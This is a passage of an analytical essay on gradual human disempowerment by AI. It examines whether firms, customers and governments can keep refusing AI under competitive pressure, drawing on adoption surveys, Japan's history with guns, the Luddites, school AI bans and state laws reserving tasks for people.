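An experiment in India shows why badly run firms last. Bloom and four colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free consulting to randomly chosen large textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that had received help were opening more plants. Competition had not closed the worst firms because well-run rivals lacked the managerial time to expand and take over their customers. Owners mostly trusted only relatives to run a plant, so the size of the family limited how far a firm could grow.

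AI could remove that limit, because a good owner who can copy a reliable AI manager as often as needed is no longer held back by a shortage of relatives to work as managers. The productivity gaps are therefore good evidence that firms could survive refusal when good management was hard to copy, but weaker evidence about a time when firms may be able to buy it.

### Do adopters outgrow the rest?

So far there is little sign that competition punishes firms for not using AI. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, compared British firms that used AI in 2023 with firms that did not. The spread of productivity in the two groups was almost identical. Their data leave out finance, one of the heavier users of AI, and 2023 was very early in AI adoption.

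Later surveys asked managers directly. Yotzov and colleagues questioned managers around the end of 2025, and 89 per cent said AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In DSIT's survey, 77 per cent of British firms using AI had seen no change in revenue since adopting it, and 12 per cent had seen a rise. But more than half of the firms using AI said their staff had become more productive. Perhaps the time staff saved did not turn into sales, or perhaps managers overrated a tool they had chosen.

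Managers expect more from the next three years. Those in the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent on average, and American managers expected 2.25 per cent. If the whole 1.4 per cent became extra growth for adopters and none went to anyone else, s would be a little under half a per cent a year, and adopters would need almost 600 years to go from 20 to 80 per cent of the market.

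This is not a reliable forecast, because the managers were describing the uses of AI they could imagine at the turn of 2026, and AI has improved a good deal since. But the selection argument works only if s is large, and the managers did not expect it to be.

Even a clear growth gap would be hard to attribute to AI, because the firms that adopt it already differ from the others. Poquiz and Nguyen found that adoption rose steadily with the quality of management, and the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* cites early data suggesting that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI. Such firms would probably have grown faster than others even without it. In the four-country survey, more productive firms used AI more, but if nine in ten managers saw no effect on productivity, most of those firms must have been productive already.

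In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues tried to separate AI's effect on American companies from the effect of being well run. They used the fact that some companies had closer ties to universities that trained many AI specialists, which pushed those companies towards AI for reasons unrelated to their management. Companies that hired more of these specialists between 2010 and 2018 grew faster. A fairly large difference in hiring (one standard deviation) went with sales about a fifth higher after eight years, a growth gap of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the companies that hired more would take well over a century to go from 20 to 80 per cent of combined sales. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated in companies that were already large, and the study period ended before today's chatbots.

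In an early 2026 survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms, those that had gone beyond chatbots were more likely to have cut staff because of AI (Etheridge and Morais, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*). Over half of the firms used AI, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT, but about one in ten had a system built for its own operations. Roughly one in five firms with such a system had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3 per cent of those with only general tools. Official statistics reported by The Next Web (2026) give a similarly low average, with 4 per cent of British businesses that use AI saying it had reduced their headcount.

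If competition favours firms that adopt AI, the advantage would start with these cuts, because wages are the largest cost at many firms. That may be starting at one firm in fifty. But the firms that bought such a system may have been the ones that already wanted fewer staff, so the system may not have caused the cuts. Heavier use also doesn't reliably bring growth. Staff at the medical-device company sold more after it halved their quota of AI questions.

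### Firms that expect to give in

American firms are nonetheless taking up AI quickly. The growth of firms that already use it cannot explain this, because the Census figure counts firms, not sales. The figure rises mainly because firms decide to adopt, though new firms and closures also contribute. It rose from about 17 to 24.6 per cent in eleven months. In the model, that is a rate of around 50 per cent a year, almost all of which must come from copying.

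Firms might copy others in adopting AI because they can see that it pays, or because they think they have no choice. DSIT followed up its survey with 100 longer interviews between March and May 2025, and published them in 2026. Interviewers asked firms that neither used AI nor planned to whether its adoption in their industry was inevitable, and most said it was. A large technology company called it "pretty much inevitable". A large transport company said it would be surprised if it wasn't using AI, or at least looking into it, by 2030. Very few thought AI would never have a part in their business, and those few mostly did manual work or dealt with customers face to face.

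Many firms that had adopted AI gave staying competitive as their main reason, and one large company called AI "imperative to survival". Adopters also tended to believe that they would fall behind without AI and that most businesses already used it, although only 16 per cent of British businesses did at the time.

Those firms were reacting to competition that mostly did not exist yet. Suppose ten bakeries in a town each hear that the others are buying AI to write their advertisements, so each pays £2,000 a year for the same software. The town eats as much bread as before and no bakery gains customers from another, so together they lose £20,000 a year. No owner dares to cancel first. Each would say that competition had forced the purchase, though the owners might have avoided it by talking frankly to each other.

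The share of British firms using AI doubled within a year of those interviews. This does not prove that the believers were right about the pressure, because the same thing would have happened if they had been wrong and had acted on their belief. A false belief is easier to correct than a real cost disadvantage. Publishing accurate figures on how many rivals use AI, and what they gain, would remove some of the pressure, but not the pressure on the accountancy firm whose rival has cut its costs by 40 per cent.

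Some non-adopters also expected to use AI because they thought it would improve. One transport firm had no use for driverless cars but thought it would have a use for driverless lorries. When a firm like that calls adoption "inevitable", it is making a reasonable forecast that the product will improve.

### Customers who pay for people

Some customers prefer to buy from people, which could cancel out the higher costs of a firm that refuses AI. A few of the firms DSIT interviewed were counting on this preference. Creative businesses feared that AI would make their work less distinctive, and a small retailer worried about "the loss of personal service".

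People do value human work for its own sake in some settings. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer told people that a product was made either by hand or by machine. People found the handmade version more attractive, partly because they felt it contained love. They were keener to buy handmade products as presents for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. This preference helps potters and wedding-cake makers more than payroll bureaus, whose customers don't care whether the product conveys love.

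Customers also have to know whether a person did the work. A diner can see the waiter, but someone who orders a translation sees only the text, so a firm that used AI can claim that a person wrote it. Without a label that customers trust, that firm can charge the same premium as a competitor that bears the extra cost of human work.

The preference covers only the part of the business that customers see. A small manufacturer told DSIT that AI would never replace its face-to-face meetings, but expected smaller teams to do the back-end processing. A hotel can keep its receptionists and still let AI set prices, choose suppliers and screen applicants. AI could then make more and more of the hotel's decisions even though guests were paying for human company.

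The kind of market change Nelson and Winter describe helps refusers here. While most firms rely on people, human work earns no premium because it is common. If only a tenth of an industry still relied on people, every customer who wanted human work would have to buy from that tenth, and those firms could charge more. If they could then charge enough to grow as fast as the adopters, s would be zero and the adopters' share would settle at 90 per cent. This would be a plateau rather than a delay, the sort of evidence that would support "partial" disempowerment.

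Most customers pay out of their wages, though, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that households will have less to spend if wages fall and governments do not redistribute heavily. Suppose 1,000 households each spend an extra £500 a year on things made by people. That £500,000 would pay 20 people £25,000 each. If 300 of these households lose their jobs to AI and stop spending the extra, the remaining £350,000 would pay only 14 people. The six who lose their jobs can't afford the extra either. Customers therefore become less able to protect jobs as more people need them to.

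A good deal of human work might still survive. If AI made everything else cheaper, people who kept their wages might have more to spend on human work. The owners of companies and machines that Tom Davidson describes would also have plenty of money, and rich people have long liked being served by other people. But the workers would depend on the tastes of a small number of employers, like Victorian servants, who were needed but had very little say in how the country was run.

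### Where refusal can last

These considerations suggest where a firm could go on refusing AI, and what would put an end to it.

| Firm | What protects it | What would end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| The only dentist in a remote town | Patients have nowhere else to go | A chain opens a branch nearby |
| A family manufacturer with a 15% margin, whose rivals save 5% with AI | It still makes a profit at its rivals' prices | The saving grows beyond its margin |
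| A maker of handmade furniture | Customers know who made it and pay extra | Customers' incomes fall, or rivals fake the label |
| An accountancy firm where the law requires human review | Its rivals must pay for the same review | The law changes, or the review becomes a formality |
| A large car insurer owned by shareholders | Very little | |

The insurer faces much more competitive pressure than the dentist. Its customers compare prices online once a year, see little difference between policies, and have little loyalty to the company. Its shareholders can sell if a rival's profits rise. It might keep refusing AI for some years if the technology saves its rivals only 1 or 2 per cent, as most managers expected at the turn of 2026, but it could not do so for long if the saving were 20 per cent.

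Firms like the insurer matter more for gradual disempowerment than the dentist or the furniture maker, because large firms employ most American workers and make decisions about many more people. The furniture maker's refusal protects the jobs in one workshop. For people to remain necessary at the insurer, its managers need either evidence that AI saves too little to be worth the trouble or a rule that also binds their competitors.

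## Governments, rivalry and collective refusal

A government can make a rule that binds every insurer in the country, so that no insurer loses customers by keeping its staff. But governments also adopt AI, and people can't switch to another provider when an army or a ministry uses AI on them. Countries compete with each other too, and one that limits AI may fall behind one that does not.

### People who never chose it

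In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of the phone calls Palestinians make each day and using AI to help analyse them. The callers had not adopted any AI themselves, and someone in Gaza could have avoided being recorded only by giving up the telephone. Even then, the recordings would probably have included relatives talking about them.

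The unit kept the recordings on Microsoft's servers, and some Microsoft employees protested. In September the company cut the unit off from some of its storage and AI services. According to the *Guardian*, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's servers instead.

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, is an administrative example. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial in six states, in which technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, though a licensed clinician must make the final decision on any refusal. A woman in Ohio whose doctor wants to operate on her arthritic knee may never learn that an AI program reviewed the request. She could switch to a private Medicare plan, but most of those have required advance approval for years.

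Kulveit and colleagues say that governments may use AI in this way because they fear falling behind other states, want cheaper administration or want more control. An AI official does not take bribes, build a following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Only the first reason involves foreign rivals. Medicare's trial is meant to save money, and a country with no rivals might still want to run it.

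### Rivalry between states

Allan Dafoe's argument that competition "forces us through" the door, which he set out in 2015 as military–economic adaptationism, applies to societies as well as firms. Societies compete for territory, trade and security, and some technologies make a society richer or better armed than its neighbours. A society that rejects such a technology may lose land, markets or independence to one that adopts it. Its leaders can usually foresee this, so they adopt the technology before it happens. Over long periods and large areas, technology therefore follows a fairly predictable course, whatever people in any one place want.

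On this view, a village may choose freely for a generation, but a continent mostly cannot do so over two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues quote a harsher version from MacInnes and others (2024), who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Competition often closes firms but rarely eliminates states. There are only about 200 states, and conquest has eliminated hardly any since 1945, so the pressure on them must work mainly through fear of what a rival might do. Milner and Solstad looked for this pattern in two hundred years of data in *Technological Change and the International System*. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated, and that governments promoted technology partly because they worried about foreign competition. This is good evidence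 for Dafoe's view on the speed of adoption, but weaker evidence on whether a determined government could have held out.

How long a government could keep restricting AI depends on how much it gives up by doing so. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size and each spends 2 per cent of its income on its armed forces. One restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other grows by 5 per cent. After 24 years the second economy is twice as large, and the first country has to spend 4 per cent of its income to match its rival's forces. Several countries spent more than that during the Cold War. But if the rival grew by 10 per cent a year, its economy would be twice as large within about nine years and four times as large within 19. A weapon that could decide a war by itself would leave even less time.

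Fear does not always lead to adoption either. In the nineteenth century, Western powers threatened both Japan and China, but while Japan modernised its state, China's Qing dynasty failed to. To explain the difference, Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025) draws attention to what the two ruling elites believed. Dafoe could reply that the Qing dynasty fell in 1912, so refusing was possible but did not last.

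### Did Japan give up the gun?

People who think a society can give up a useful technology often cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote that the Japanese adopted firearms eagerly in the sixteenth century, then returned to the sword and used almost no guns for more than two hundred years after 1637. He drew broad lessons from this, including that an economy can stop growing and still support a prosperous and civilised life. In *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

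Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings from local records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two households, and 586 in 1836. These households used their guns to hunt, and farmers elsewhere used guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. After a large revolt in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his domain, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

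The Japanese largely gave up shooting at each other. Lords and villagers informally agreed not to fire on each other, so villagers who brought guns to a protest used them only for signalling. In 1610 the shogunate, the military government, threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villages also decided who could have a gun. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted.

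Japan is therefore quite a good example of limits on use, though a poor one of non-use, since guns were common. Rules about who could use them and for what held fairly well until the nineteenth century. The equivalent for AI would be a country where nearly everybody uses chatbots but no program may refuse a benefit claim.

Isolation helped. The shogunate had beaten its last serious domestic enemies by 1638, and it controlled the main gunmakers and most foreign trade. No foreign army threatened the country for two centuries. Officials knew from 1643 of the flintlock, a gun that fires without a burning cord, but hardly anyone adopted it. In 1853 an American squadron arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Twenty years later Japan had a new government and a conscript army with modern rifles.

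The return of foreign rivals ended Japan's neglect of better weapons within a generation, as Dafoe would expect. Rivalry did not threaten the domestic rules in the same way, because lords and villagers who agreed not to shoot each other gave no advantage to anyone abroad. No large country is as isolated now as Japan was, but a small one may have a protector. Costa Rica has managed without an army since 1948, partly because it belongs to a regional defence pact that includes the United States. The Amish similarly depend on a government that tolerates them.

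### The state against the Luddites

Jedlička cites the Luddites as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance, but grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The Luddites' direct effects were short-lived because the British state suppressed the revolt. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Most of the workers could not vote, and the law banned trade unions, so they had few other ways to press their case.

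The government still had to rely on people to suppress the Luddites. The historian E. P. Thompson describes an attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire in April 1812, when a soldier guarding the building would not fire because he might hit one of his brothers. A court martial sentenced him to 300 lashes, which could have killed him, though the mill's owner had the flogging stopped after 25.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers have restrained governments throughout history. A government cannot treat people too badly if its police and soldiers come from among them, because they may refuse orders or let somebody overthrow it. Autonomous weapons would have no such ties to the population. AI surveillance could also help a government find the organisers of a protest before it started. The Luddites kept their secrets for months because their neighbours would not inform on them. Keeping such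 secrets would be much harder in a town where software analysed every phone call.

Suppressing a revolt did not always bring the machines back. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England broke threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Labour was cheap, so many farmers saved little by using a machine and were not sorry to have an excuse to do without one. In the selection model's terms, s was small, and even a defeated revolt was enough to delay adoption.

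### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička's August 2026 paper uses this history to criticize the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues describe loops in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out loops that limit the process. For example, job losses could provoke protests, which could lead to laws that slow the losses.

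Jedlička's criticism is a bit unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI, which somebody would have to demand. But they say little about who would oppose AI or how the opposition would organise, and Jedlička is right that people in their account mostly watch what happens.

Jedlička expects people who share a grievance to form groups and act on it. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Others would organise on the opposite side, including employees of AI companies and everyone whose income depends on those companies. Jedlička calls them "AI-loyalists" and thinks open conflict between the two camps is possible.

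Kulveit and colleagues would question how much leverage opponents have, since strikes and unpaid taxes lose their force once AI does the work and brings in the revenue. Elections would continue, but ministers might depend on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, so they would risk less by ignoring the results.

These replies describe a later stage than the present one. Governments still get most of their money from people's wages and spending, and people still staff their armies, so for now collective refusal can put pressure on them. But AI has not yet given most people a reason to refuse, since few employers say it has cost jobs. By the time job losses are large enough to cause mass protests, the protesters may have less bargaining power.

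Jedlička answers that people respond to what they expect. A bank fails if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act early enough to prevent it, making the prediction false. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions redirect AI's development the "social singularity". But expectations can also encourage adoption. The British firms that called AI inevitable were preparing to adopt it for that reason.

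Jedlička's second mechanism is reactance, the psychological term for the urge to get back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. It might explain why some people resent AI more the more often they hear that they have no choice. But people have to notice a loss before they can react to it. A programmer with an 80 per cent AI quota notices it every day, but the woman in Ohio might not, and most indirect exposure is like hers.

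The third mechanism is that political systems will adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger labour protections, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and that China's ruling party can restrain deployment if it wants to. Disempowerment would then be unlikely to happen everywhere at once, and slower countries could learn from the mistakes of faster ones. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these differences could also be dangerous, because if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

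Jedlička does not claim that resistance would win. Rulers who suppress a revolt may be stronger for decades afterwards, and disempowerment might continue for a long time much as Kulveit and colleagues describe before anything interrupted it. But the critique shows that uninterrupted disempowerment is only one possibility. Whether the alternatives are better for people depends on what laws they can secure through opposition while it still has some power.

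### School bans

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI for pupils from age two through eighth grade (about age 13). It lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city has also banned companion chatbots in every grade (Fortune, *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils in the same week. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, attributes both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools.

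The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave reasons that Jedlička might have predicted. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), a transcript from the mayor's office, he objects to the technology industry's suggestion that AI in early education is inevitable, and says that the only studies showing benefits for children of this age came from companies that stood to profit.

The bans apply to schools, so a child can still open a chatbot at home. Klein reports that they may be hard to enforce even in class, because so many digital products now include AI.

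No rival gains much from a one-year pause. If AI tutors help ten-year-olds, children in other cities will get somewhat ahead, and employers might notice in the 2030s. If AI instead weakens children's skills, as some experiments suggest it does for adults, New York's children will be ahead. A year is also too short to much change how many teachers the city needs.

The city does not extend its doubts about AI's inevitability to adults. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools promises to teach every high school student to use AI responsibly, because they will enter a workplace that increasingly relies on it. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely. On that view, the ban delays adoption until children are old enough and does not try to change what they will find when they leave school.

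### Tasks reserved for people

Illinois has gone further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bans anyone from offering therapy in the state through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it treat clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation, and the law has no end date.

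The law binds people and companies that offer therapy, but not their clients. Someone in Chicago who confides in a general-purpose chatbot breaks no law, and its maker probably doesn't either unless it markets the chatbot as therapy. Some people will do this because they cannot find or afford a therapist, and the law doesn't help them. But it protects therapists from the kind of competition that ruined the translator. A company in Indiana may be able to provide AI therapy at a tenth of the price, but can't legally sell it in Illinois.

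California applies the same approach to insurance. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional may decide that a health insurer will refuse to cover care as medically unnecessary. Every insurer that the state regulates has to follow this rule, so none of them loses customers to a competitor that doesn't. Whether the doctors really decide depends, as with the structural engineer, on how much time they get for each case.

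Laws like these also face federal pressure. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order described the country as being in a race with its adversaries. Illinois's limits on AI in therapy have little to do with any such race, but governments that feel threatened may still treat every limit as a handicap, including those that give a rival no advantage.

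### AI in the 2026 midterms

Candidates from both American parties campaigned on AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. They talked about jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses and will control them for at least two years from January 2027.

Campaign groups funded by the AI industry spent money on the elections, and so did groups favouring stricter safety rules. That is the organised pressure on both sides that Jedlička expects.

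The elections have not yet produced any binding rules. A new law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Whether foreign rivals would gain depends on what Congress passes. A rule about children's chatbots would put the United States at very little disadvantage, while a cap on the computing power that companies use to train models could help China unless China accepted one too.

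### Which limits need agreement between states

A country needs others to agree to a limit when a rival without that limit would gain something it could use against the first country. Much of what people want to protect doesn't meet this condition, because therapy, schooling, benefit decisions and court rulings mostly take place where people live. Suppose a country with an income of £3 trillion a year hired 50,000 more officials at £50,000 each, so that a person could properly consider every benefit claim before the state refused it. This would cost £2.5 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the country's income, and no rival could overtake it because of that. But a hundred such rules would cost about 8 per cent, and a government worried about its neighbours would start to object well before then.

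Work that is traded across borders is harder to protect from automation. A government can require human translators in its own courts, but it can't make foreign customers pay for human translation. If it bans AI translation at home, its publishers may order AI translations from abroad unless the ban also covers imports. A large market has more power over foreign companies. The European Union applies its AI Act to those that sell AI systems there, so it can bind them without a treaty, but only while they want European customers.

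Taxes on AI revenue depend more on cooperation between governments, because companies can move their profits abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent in tax. In 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies from much of this arrangement after the United States threatened to retaliate. A country that planned to replace wages with an income paid from AI taxes, as Davidson suggests, would need a more durable agreement.

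Limits on military AI and on the development of the most capable systems most need agreement between states. An army that insists on human approval for each strike may lose to one that does not, if the delay matters in battle. Davidson hopes that coordination will be manageable because few states lead in AI. That is most plausible here, since a deal between the United States and China would cover most of the strongest systems, but compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit a factory and test what it makes, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and an army could change one into the other with a software update.

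A treaty would also not remove governments' desire to control their own citizens. Some governments would like police who never refuse an order, whether or not neighbouring countries have them. Their citizens would have to prevent this, and they have a better chance while the government still needs them as taxpayers and police officers.
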